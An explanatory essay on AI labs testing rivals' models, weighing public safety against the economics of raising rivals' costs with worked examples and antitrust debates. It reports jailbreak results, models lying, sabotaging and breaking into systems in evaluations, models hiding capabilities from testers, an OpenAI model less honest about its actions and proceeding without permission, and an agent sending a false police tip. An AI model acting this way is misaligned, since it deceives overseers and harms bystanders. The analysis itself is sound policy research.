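# Safety evaluations of competing AI labs: do they protect the public or raise rivals' costs?

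## What is a safety evaluation of a competitor, and why might it be suspect?

A cross-lab evaluation is a safety test that one AI developer runs on another developer's model. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already test their own models before release, looking for capabilities or behavior that could cause serious harm. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models. A year later Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed that rivals examine one another's models before public release. A competitor has the skill to find dangers that the developer missed. It may also profit from finding them, because a rival's model that is seen as dangerous can sell less, launch later or attract new rules. Economists call one version of this concern "raising rivals' costs", and much of the argument about cross-lab evaluation is over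 how far it applies.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Soon afterwards Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said it did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", but gave no figures. In the same interview he called DeepSeek a new competitor and argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

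Clark (2025), Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave figures that September in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, an updated R1. Specialists had rated all 24 "concerning". The model refused 4 of them, while two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. A gap that wide is probably not luck, even on 24 questions. But the member of Congress who had asked about the tests believed that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, and the Claude models refused only about half. Clark added that DeepSeek's models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". In his next paragraph, he urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from "the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers".

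So the public learned something true from a company that stood to gain by telling it. US government testers soon found the same weakness by a different method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested.

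It is less clear whether any of this cost DeepSeek business. NIST also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads of a free model are not sales, and they might have grown faster without the warnings, but nobody has shown a loss. The larger threat to a developer in DeepSeek's position is political. Just Security described proposals in Washington to keep Chinese models out of government systems and to restrict commercial dealings in them under emergency powers. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) noted that the big US labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage. But OpenAI and Google joined a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese models.

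### What the tests measure

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts and answers well, then decides when to release it and what filters to put around it. An evaluator designs a test, runs it and reports the results, but makes none of those decisions. Since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, no test can cover them all, and the results depend a good deal on what the evaluator chooses to try.

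Safety evaluations measure roughly three things, and the word "unsafe" can refer to any of them.

Some safety evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do for someone who had its full cooperation. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the model's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Such tests need elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that it shows what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists careful prompting, fine-tuning (a further round of training) and access to software tools as ways to get past refusals and avoid underestimating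 the model. Without elicitation, a low score may only mean that the tester did not try very hard.

A safety evaluation can also test a model's safeguards, meaning how well they hold up against people who want the model to do harm. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the model, and others are external filters and monitors. A model that refused everything would pass a naive version of this test but be useless, so *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, got around the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

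The last is propensity, the model's own tendency to misbehave, even without a malicious user. OpenAI (2025) described it as "the kinds of concerning behaviors models might attempt". Evaluators give the model a task and some freedom to act, then watch for lying, sabotage or breaking into systems it isn't authorized to access. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that Britain's AI Security Institute saw such deceptive and harmful conduct from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

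Clark's numbers measure safeguards, while his remark about "materially new" risks is about capability. R1-0528 was bad at refusing harmful requests but, by Anthropic's own account, could not yet do much damage by complying. Amodei had similarly told ChinaTalk that he did not think the models of early 2025 were "literally dangerous" in this way, but that they might be within a year or so. This is a reasonable warning about where a developer is heading, but it is a much weaker claim than "this product is dangerous", which is what a customer or a hurried legislator is likely to hear.

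Test results can also be wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability, from false positives, where the evaluator overestimates the danger. They expect both to become rarer as evaluators get more access and time. But more access may not remove another cause of false negatives. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can stay hidden until after release.

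Uneven effort can also skew a comparison between two companies' models. An evaluator who spends a month on jailbreaks for one model and an afternoon on the other will find the first one weaker, even if it isn't. The imbalance can be unintentional, since every lab knows its own models best. OpenAI gave this familiarity as a reason for not treating its 2025 results as exact comparisons.

### Who does the testing, and what they get to see

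Most testing is still done in-house or under contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the case for outsiders instead.

Outsiders have no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer, as that 2025 report puts it, so they have less reason to go easy on it. A competitor doesn't fit this scheme well because, although it has no obligation to the developer, it has a commercial stake in a bad result, just as the developer's own staff have a stake in a good one.

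In reciprocal testing, two developers agree to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with models that were already public, and each relaxed some external safeguards so the other could run its tests. OpenAI tested Claude through Anthropic's public interface, so its testers saw the model's answers but not its weights.

Unilateral testing requires no permission. If the model is closed, the tester has the same access as any paying customer and is subject to the same filters. If the weights are public, as with DeepSeek's R1, the tester can examine the whole model. Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek appear to have been unilateral, since neither Amodei nor Clark mentioned any agreement. A tester can make such work fairer by including its own products, as researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic did when they tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more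 than 300,000 scenarios.

Pre-release peer review would give rivals access to a model before customers can buy it. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Musk's proposal, in which competitors would get a week or two of early access and the government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem a rival had flagged. "Competitors can keep each other honest," Musk said. Currently, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, share information about threats and vulnerabilities but not unreleased models. Musk's proposal would also have made his company a reviewer of OpenAI's models while he was fighting OpenAI's chief executive in court.

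An independent evaluator sells no competing model. It may be a non-profit, a specialist firm or a government institute, and it sees only what the developer allows. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into three grades. Black-box access lets the evaluator question the model and read its answers, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Evaluators often get black-box access, and for days instead of weeks. The British institute and the specialist firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have a reason to limit access, because an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. When the evaluator is itself a competitor, the know-how goes directly to a rival.

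Clark wrote in July 2026 that everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the remark. They agree on less than this suggests if some people take "third parties" to mean a government laboratory and others take it to mean a competing company.

Evaluators with no model to sell can still work for an institution that favors one side. When the US government published its findings on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department did the testing, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

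### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise somewhat. Suppose a new rule requires a month of safety testing before each release. A lab that already tests for a month loses nothing. A competitor that used to release after a week must now pay for three more weeks of staff and computing, and it earns nothing from the model in the meantime. Some of its customers will go elsewhere, and the first lab may be able to charge them more. Whether a firm's gain outweighs the increase in its own costs depends on costs and prices in the market.

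Price cutting is different because a firm that undercuts a rival earns less on each sale and leaves the rival's costs unchanged, while customers pay less, at least for a while. Winning customers with a better product does not raise rivals' costs in this sense either. A rival that loses customers has fewer sales over which to spread the expense of training its models, but that happens in any competition where fixed costs are large, and the term would be useless if it covered every such case.

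Honest comparison is hard to separate from raising a rival's costs, because one publication can easily do both. If Anthropic publishes accurate refusal rates and some buyers switch to Claude, those buyers are better informed and the market is working as it should. The same figures can also raise DeepSeek's costs by leading to retraining, a delayed launch, legal fees or compliance with a new law. In his answers to Congress, Clark gives refusal figures, which are a comparison, and close by asks that DeepSeek be denied infrastructure, which would make a competitor's inputs scarcer.

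The safety test was not necessarily a pretext. Amodei argued for chip controls mostly on grounds of national power and of gaining time, so that American labs could use part of their lead to make their systems safe. He said that he had long held that view, and that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He also told ChinaTalk that if one Western company looks much more responsible than the rest, that "really creates incentives for regulators to go after the other players". Amodei offered this as a way to improve every company's behaviour, but an economist would describe raising rivals' costs in nearly the same words.

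### Motive, accuracy and effect

Arguments about cross-lab evaluation tend to confuse three questions: why the company ran the test and published it, whether the finding is correct, and whether publication left the public better off. Answering one may not answer the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Anthropic's motive for evaluating DeepSeek looks mixed, and outsiders cannot settle it. Anthropic had a competitor to worry about and a long-standing concern with biological weapons, and either would explain what it did. The evidence that the evaluation was accurate is stronger, because a second tester using different methods found the same weakness. The evaluation's effect is the least certain of the three. Judging it would require knowing whether DeepSeek strengthened its safeguards in response, whether anyone was safer as a result, and what buyers lost if restrictions took a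 cheap model off the market.

A purely self-interested test can be accurate and useful. A lab that looks for weaknesses in a rival's filters only to embarrass it may still find a real one, and the public benefits if the rival fixes it. Sincere evaluators can also do harm by getting the answer wrong. With only a few days and no access to the model's internals, they may overestimate a danger and delay a useful model, or miss a danger and reassure everybody. Even a correct finding can do harm if it gives a working jailbreak to people who will use it, or if lawmakers respond to a weakness in refusals with a ban that only a dangerous capability would justify.

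Motive still matters, mainly because a company can choose which tests to run and which results to publish. It can mislead readers with true results by running tests on which its rival does badly and not reporting those on which its own model does worse. Replication will not reveal this, since the published results are accurate. It would help to know which tests the company ran, on whose models and with how much effort, including the tests it never published.

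## When does it pay a firm to raise its rivals' costs?

Economists took decades to work out exactly when a firm gains from a measure that also costs it money. Director and Levi came close in *Law and the Future* (1956). As Hylton points out in *A Note on Director & Levi (1956)*, they saw that a monopolist might gain from restrictions that burden its rivals more than itself. This would be an exception to the argument, made by scholars at their own University of Chicago, that a monopolist gains nothing by imposing extra restrictions on its customers because it has to give up something in return.

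In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson explained how a firm could gain by raising its rivals' costs. He studied an allegation that a large coal producer had encouraged the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. Higher wages hurt the large producer too, but it relied more on machinery and less on labor than small mines did. If wages were 60% of a small mine's costs and 30% of a large one's, a 10% raise would add 6% to the small mine's costs and only 3% to the large one's.

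### A dominant firm and its small competitors

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned the idea into a general model with one dominant firm and many small competitors. Each competitor is too small to affect the market price, so it keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The dominant firm sets its price knowing that it will serve only the customers the small firms don't.

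If something makes production more expensive for all the small firms, they offer less at any given price. That leaves more customers for the dominant firm and lets it charge more. The dominant firm gains if, at its old level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does. For example, if it sells 1,000 units, and the price rises by $3 and its average cost by $2, it makes $1,000 more without changing its output. It can usually gain even more by adjusting its output.

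The size of the price rise depends on how buyers and small firms respond. Let m be the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and f their share of the market. Let s be the elasticity of their supply, meaning the percentage by which they expand when the price rises by 1%, and e the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut back. With the dominant firm's output held fixed, the price rises by

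m ÷ (1 + e/(f × s)).

If the small firms have half the market, s is 2 and e is 1, adding $4 to their costs raises the price by $2. The dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than $2. If buyers can easily do without the product and e is 9, the same $4 raises the price by only 40 cents, and the strategy is much less likely to pay.

Salop and Scheffman thought firms were more likely to raise their rivals' costs than to engage in predatory pricing, selling below cost until a rival leaves and then raising the price. A large firm that sells below cost loses money faster than its smaller victim and recovers it only later, if at all. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, whether or not anyone leaves the market, and doesn't need large cash reserves. A mandatory product standard, for example, may cost the dominant firm almost nothing. Rivals therefore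 have more reason to take the threat seriously, especially if the firm can make the change hard to reverse.

Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that even a firm with no control over the market price can gain from raising its rivals' costs if those higher costs push the price up. They also acknowledged that few general conclusions follow. The price can fall if the change makes the small firms' supply much more sensitive to price. The small firms' profits can rise, in which case the conduct looks more like collusion than predation. Total welfare can rise if production moves from a high-cost competitor to a low-cost dominant firm.

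### A worked example

In a simple example, firms A and B are the only sellers of a product, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell. Each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition. If B sells 30 units, A does best by selling 30 as well. The price is then 40, and A makes a profit of 30 on each unit, or 900 in total. B is in the same position, so neither has a reason to change.

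A safety rule now adds 2 to A's unit cost and 8 to B's, raising them to 12 and 18. In this market, a firm's best output is one third of (100 − twice its own cost + its rival's cost), and its profit is the square of its output. So A sells (100 − 24 + 18)/3, or about 31.3, and B sells (100 − 36 + 12)/3, or about 25.3. Together they sell 56.7 and the price is 43.3. A's profit rises to about 982 and B's falls to about 642.

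If A keeps selling 30 units, B responds to its higher cost by selling 4 fewer, half the size of its cost increase, and the price rises by 4. A's cost rises by only 2, so it earns 2 more on every unit. (A then sells a little more, which brings the price down to 43.3.) With A's sales held fixed, the price rises by half of B's cost increase, so A gains whenever B's increase is more than twice its own. If the rule added 4 to A's cost instead of 2, A would earn exactly 900 again, and at 5 it would lose, even though B's cost would still have risen by more. The factor of two is specific to this example, but in Salop and Scheffman's model, too, whether a firm gains depends on how the rise in price compares with the rise in its own cost.

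### What the rule costs everyone

Consumers lose because they pay more and buy less. In this example, their surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) is half the square of the quantity sold. It falls from 1,800 to about 1,606, a loss of 194. The two firms' combined profit falls from 1,800 to about 1,624, a loss of 176, because B loses much more than A gains. The rule costs consumers and firms about 371 together. About 265 of that is compliance spending, and the other 106 is the value of sales that no longer take place.

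So the rule is worth having only if it prevents more than 371 in harm. The example assumes that the harm falls on outsiders and that safety doesn't increase demand. If it did, consumers might be better off even at the higher price, as Salop and Scheffman note.

A's gain of 82 does not show whether the rule is good, because A earns 982 whether or not the rule prevents a disaster.

A's incentives do matter when there is more than one way to write the rule. Suppose another version gives the public the same protection but adds only 2 to each firm's cost:

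| | No rule | Adds 2 to A, 8 to B | Adds 2 to each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price | 40 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| A's profit | 900 | 982 | 860 |
| B's profit | 900 | 642 | 860 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 1,606 | 1,721 |
| Total | 3,600 | 3,229 | 3,442 |

The even-handed version costs society only 158, but A would be better off with no rule than with it. A therefore has a reason to insist that only the version that costs B 8 is safe enough, and a regulator who relies on A for technical advice may never hear about the even-handed version.

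### Fixed costs

The rule in the example adds a cost to every unit sold. Much of the cost of testing a model before release, by contrast, is fixed, because the work is the same whether the model will have a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $10 million test is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of responsible AI, accordingly lists compliance costs among the things that can reinforce concentration in the industry.

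A higher fixed cost doesn't change the price while both firms stay in the market, because making one more unit costs the same as before. It helps a firm only if its rival leaves or never enters. Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that raising rivals' fixed costs can be profitable even for a firm whose own fixed costs rise at least as much.

A and B again start out earning 900 each, but now a testing rule costs each firm 950 regardless of how much it sells. If both stay in the market, each loses 50. If B leaves, A sells 45 units at a price of 55 and earns 2,025, or 1,075 after paying for the tests. That is more than the 900 it earned with a competitor and no rule, and A would still earn more than 900 if its own tests cost 1,100. Consumers lose about 788, four times as much as under the per-unit rule.

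Hviid and Olczak argue that B leaves because it expects A to stay. B can work out that A would have been foolish to bring in the rule if A meant to leave. B may leave even if it is no less efficient than A.

This strategy is riskier than Salop and Scheffman's. If the tests cost 400 instead of 950, both firms can stay, and A has given up 400 for nothing. Hviid and Olczak concede that firms that have already spent the money may also stay for a while at a loss. They may then compete less hard so that everyone can cover the cost, which would also be bad for consumers.

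Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a firm may argue for an expensive rule on its own industry because it expects to have fewer competitors afterwards. The firm can look public-spirited because it seems to be arguing against its own interest. An AI company's willingness to pay for required testing is therefore weak evidence of its motive, particularly if the company is large.

### Innovating to tighten a standard

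Firms can also influence how strict a standard is by making it cheaper to meet. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled this as a four-stage game. A regulator announces an environmental standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to comply, the regulator revises the standard based on their progress, and the firms then compete for customers.

A firm that develops a cheap technology for complying with a standard can expect the regulator to tighten that standard. Tightening raises the firm's own costs, which discourages it from searching hard for such technology. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But a tighter standard also raises the costs of competitors that lack the technology, which gives the firm a reason to invest in developing it.

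Puller solved the model numerically for one set of assumptions. When the regulator was free to revise the standard, a monopolist, which had no rivals to hurt, did not innovate at all, and society got 83% of the possible gain from regulation. When the regulator could commit to a standard in advance, society got 98%. With two firms, the figures were 99% and 100%. Neither firm held back, because the other might innovate and raise its costs. In this model, the wish to hurt a competitor does the public some good. Puller cautions that the results are sensitive to the particular equations and numbers, so they show that this can happen but not how often. He points to companies that seem to have acted this way, such as Whirlpool, which designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules.

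The effect depends on the firm keeping its technology to itself. When Puller assumed that 80% of each firm's improvements leaked to the other, both stopped innovating and the regulator set a weaker standard, although society still got about nine tenths of the possible gain. Dario Amodei has said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. A company that gives away its method gives up much of the advantage it could get from a strict standard, and may also have less reason to pay for developing the next one.

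Large differences in firms' compliance costs change the result again. In part of the range Puller examined, a firm with much lower costs innovated heavily, the regulator responded with a very strict standard, and the competitor left the market. The regulator knew the competitor would leave, but the reduction in pollution was worth more than the lost competition. When the competitor's costs were higher still, the regulator preferred not to regulate.

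### From higher costs to power over price

Raising a rival's costs harms the rival, but it may not harm anyone else. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed a two-step test for whether the harm extends beyond the rival. An investigator first asks whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, the investigator asks whether this gives the firm power over price, the ability to charge more than the competitive level.

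They illustrate the test with a maker of wooden matches, one of twenty-five, that persuades two suppliers of paper clips not to sell to one of its competitors. The agreement is spiteful but harmless, because the competitor can buy its clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs did go up, twenty-three other companies would still be making wooden matches, and customers could switch to paper matches.

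The rule that added 2 to A's cost and 8 to B's passes both steps, since it substantially raised both B's costs and the price. The outcome would be very different if the market also had twelve firms that still produced at the old cost of 10. The price would then start at 16. The rule would drive B out of the market, but the other firms would replace most of the lost output, so the price would rise only to about 16.6. A's profit would fall from 36 to about 21.

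For AI companies, the number of unaffected competitors therefore matters a great deal. A lab that damages one rival among many may mostly help the others. It stands to gain more if a new rule burdens all its rivals but not itself, or if the damaged rival was the only one holding prices down. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, a shorter 1987 article by Krattenmaker and Salop, adds that a firm can have power over price without raising its prices, if it keeps out a cheaper newcomer that would have forced them down. That possibility is relevant when established American labs warn about inexpensive Chinese models.

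The test was designed for business practices such as exclusive contracts, and it doesn't measure safety. Conduct can pass both steps and still be good for the public, just as the rule in the example is worth having if it prevents more than 371 in harm. Krattenmaker and Salop would allow exclusionary conduct if it were the only way to achieve benefits large enough to outweigh the harm. For a safety requirement, that means asking whether a cheaper requirement would protect people equally well.

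### Objections to the theory

In *Exclusion and Efficiency*, a reply in the same magazine, Liebeler argued that the test would catch nearly everything, because every property right raises somebody's costs. Ford has to pay to use a General Motors plant, and if the law let Ford use it for free, General Motors' costs would rise instead. In his view, the question is whose costs should rise, and the two-step test can't answer it. He also doubted that any court could tell what the competitive price would have been.

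Krattenmaker and Salop answer that a complaint has to pass both steps, with evidence about market shares, ease of entry and the size of the cost increase, much as in a merger review. This deals with most of the trivial cases. But Liebeler's question about whose costs should rise is worth asking about safety rules. A rule shifts the cost of an unsafe product from the people it injures to the producer and its customers. Showing that the rule raises a competitor's costs doesn't establish whether that shift is an improvement.

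They also disagreed about whose gains count. Liebeler wanted to weigh every saving in production costs, whoever received it. Krattenmaker and Salop asked why the law should protect a practice that makes shareholders $1,000 richer and consumers $800 poorer. In the worked example, a regulator who cared only about consumers would accept the rule if it prevented more than 194 worth of harm, rather than 371.

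Boudreaux, in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990), argued that rivals would resist a firm's attempt to raise their costs. If Tropicana tried to buy up all the juiciest oranges, its competitors would notice and make their own offers, and the growers would have good reason to encourage them. If Tropicana offered growers $50 for each unit they withheld from its rivals, the rivals could offer $51 to have Tropicana cut off instead, and the growers would end up with the money. Krattenmaker and Salop had already replied to this kind of argument that paying to avoid exclusion raises the rivals' costs anyway, and that consumers, who have the most to lose, don't take part in the bidding. Boudreaux answered that a bidding war raises everyone's costs and gives nobody an advantage.

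Boudreaux has the stronger argument where several suppliers sell to several buyers on equal terms. His argument is weaker when the cost comes from a law, because competitors can lobby against a bill but can't buy a substitute for legal permission to sell their product. He also thought that investors with their own money at stake would spot an emerging monopoly sooner than courts or officials and enter the market to compete with it, but they can't enter if the law keeps them out.

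Scheffman himself later took a cautious view of what the theory had achieved. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, written with Higgins, he recalls being asked, as a young economist at the Federal Trade Commission, to find a theory to support a case against the major oil companies. The companies were allegedly buying too much crude oil in order to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. He found a theory that worked, but the facts didn't fit it. The independents were growing, largely because the majors were selling them more gasoline.

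Scheffman and Higgins still think the theory is logically sound, but they complain that it produces too many false positives, because ordinary competition also hurts rivals and the models offer no way to tell the difference. Companies that have lost business are "not shy about suing", and most of their complaints are really about competition. After two decades, Scheffman and Higgins saw no convincing evidence that raising rivals' costs had been a significant problem, except where a firm uses government or the legal process to exclude competitors. They thought that danger was real and deserved more attention from enforcers.

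## How could a safety finding impose costs on a competitor?

A test result imposes costs on a developer only when somebody acts on it, such as the developer's own managers, an official, a court, a purchasing department or an investor. Some of these need much less evidence than others to act, so a competitor with a weak finding would do more damage through them.

### Delay, repair and retesting

Usually the developer decides whether to delay a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's own tests had found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and too ready to proceed without permission. If a competitor had submitted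 the same finding, OpenAI could have rerun the test and decided for itself whether to delay. A weak finding from a competitor therefore probably wouldn't delay a release when the developer makes the decision.

An official who can force a delay may know much less about the model than its developer does. In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government received a report from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also develops its own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the researchers had found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (a way of attacking one). On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign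 employees. Anthropic complied by shutting down Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every customer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things, and that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but if it was right, the finding was good evidence that someone could get past a safeguard, but not that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Amazon earns money when its customers use Claude, so this is not an obvious case of sabotage. Still, it suggests that a competitor who wanted to stop a release could do so with little evidence.

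The suspension lasted 18 days. A developer that earned $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $490 million in sales over that time, minus whatever its customers spent on its other models instead.

Anthropic also had to repair the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks the reported behavior, and says it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the classifier. The burden goes beyond engineering, because a stricter filter also tends to block harmless work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which its filters blocked only as a precaution.

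A developer should pay to fix a real and serious flaw, no matter who found it or why, but repairing a trivial one costs the developer money and makes the product worse.

### Liability after a written warning

Someone who sues a developer for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. What is reasonable depends partly on what the developer knew or should have known. A dated letter from a competitor describing a flaw is good evidence that the developer knew about it.

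A common way to assess reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a fix costs $2 million and an accident would cost $100 million. If the developer has reason to think the chance of an accident is 1%, the expected harm is $1 million and leaving the flaw alone is defensible. If a competitor then sends credible evidence that the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $5 million and doing nothing looks negligent. A jury that thinks the developer knowingly ignored the danger may also award punitive damages, which in the United States can far exceed the victim's loss.

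The developer can lose in court only if someone is injured, sues, and shows that the flaw described in the letter contributed to the injury. A false warning will rarely lead to that. But even a weak warning can cost the developer money without a lawsuit, because its lawyers will want engineers to investigate the warning and record why they did or didn't act. Answering a letter properly costs much more than sending one. A developer may therefore prefer that competitors not test its models, although a court can still hold it responsible for flaws it should have known about.

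Some people want to hold AI developers liable for harm regardless of how careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, compares this to dangerous-animal laws, which in many places require a tiger's owner to compensate anyone it hurts. Strict liability would make a competitor's letter warning of a flaw less threatening, since the developer would owe compensation whether or not it had been warned. It would also make the letter more welcome, because the developer would want to know about any flaw it would have to pay for. Kahn notes drawbacks, including the risk of discouraging open-source AI.

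### Purchasing, insurance and capital

A government agency can stop buying from a developer before any accident happens, and it may not need a safety finding either. Sekulich (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* that Anthropic was already fighting a separate order to stop agencies from using its tools when the government suspended Fable 5. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the Pentagon blacklisted the company because it refused to allow its technology to be used in autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August. An official who already wants to exclude a supplier could easily use a competitor's weak finding as a justification. A court may reverse the decision, but the supplier will have lost months of sales by then.

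Companies can also exclude a supplier. The decision is usually made by a purchasing or compliance department that would rather avoid blame than investigate a technical dispute. Some customers may leave because the product has become more trouble to use. After the Fable 5 directive, for example, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

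After a bad safety report, insurers could raise a developer's premiums or refuse to cover certain kinds of harm. Investors could pay less for its shares. A company that sells $50 billion of new shares at a price 1% lower raises $500 million less. This is especially relevant now for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Investors can react to a headline within minutes, so a weak finding could easily move the price, but other investors would then have a reason to check the finding and buy if it was wrong. There is no well-documented case of one lab's evaluation raising another's premiums or cost of capital, so these effects are still mostly conjecture.

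### A rule modelled on the finding

A legislature usually takes months or years to turn a finding into a law, which gives the developer time to dispute the finding. The executive branch can act much faster. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security problems and fix them without waiting to be told, alert officials to malicious use, and help write standards for later models. A report about one jailbreak had led to duties that would continue after the jailbreak was fixed.

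Companies that had nothing to do with the original problem may also face new duties. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. Kahn writes that the White House responded by ordering Anthropic and the other frontier developers to disclose any such incidents and help repair the damage.

A lab that campaigns for a rule based on its rival's flaw will probably have to obey the rule too. It gains if it can comply much more cheaply than its rival, for example because it has already solved the problem, or if the compliance cost is fixed and drives out smaller competitors. The campaign also risks damaging buyers' trust in the whole industry, including the lab itself. A weak finding can still lead to a bad rule if the demonstration is vivid and lawmakers already wanted to act.

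### Lost customers

When a bank reads an accurate report and switches to a safer model, that is ordinary competition, even if the tester makes the safer model and profits from the switch. The bank could also have decided that the riskier model was cheap enough to justify the risk. A ban would have removed that choice. If the report is wrong, the bank pays to switch and gets no benefit.

Buyers may reward safety even if no competitor exposes a rival's flaws. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces penalties or a damaged reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then add their own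 training before they compete for customers.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, each agency invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. The provider may invest too little, because bargaining lets it recover, through higher fees, only part of what a safer model saves its customers. Suppose extra safety work would cost the provider $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If the provider can recover only half of those savings, it won't do the work, even though it and its customers would be $4 million better off in total.

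These incentives depend on buyers bearing the cost of accidents and knowing how safe the AI model is. Tsoy assumes buyers know this, but in practice a travel agency may have little idea, and an accurate comparison by a competing lab could help it choose. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. An agency has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, because most of the victims would be other people. Exposure by a competing lab or a regulator matters more for these risks.

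### What the tester learns

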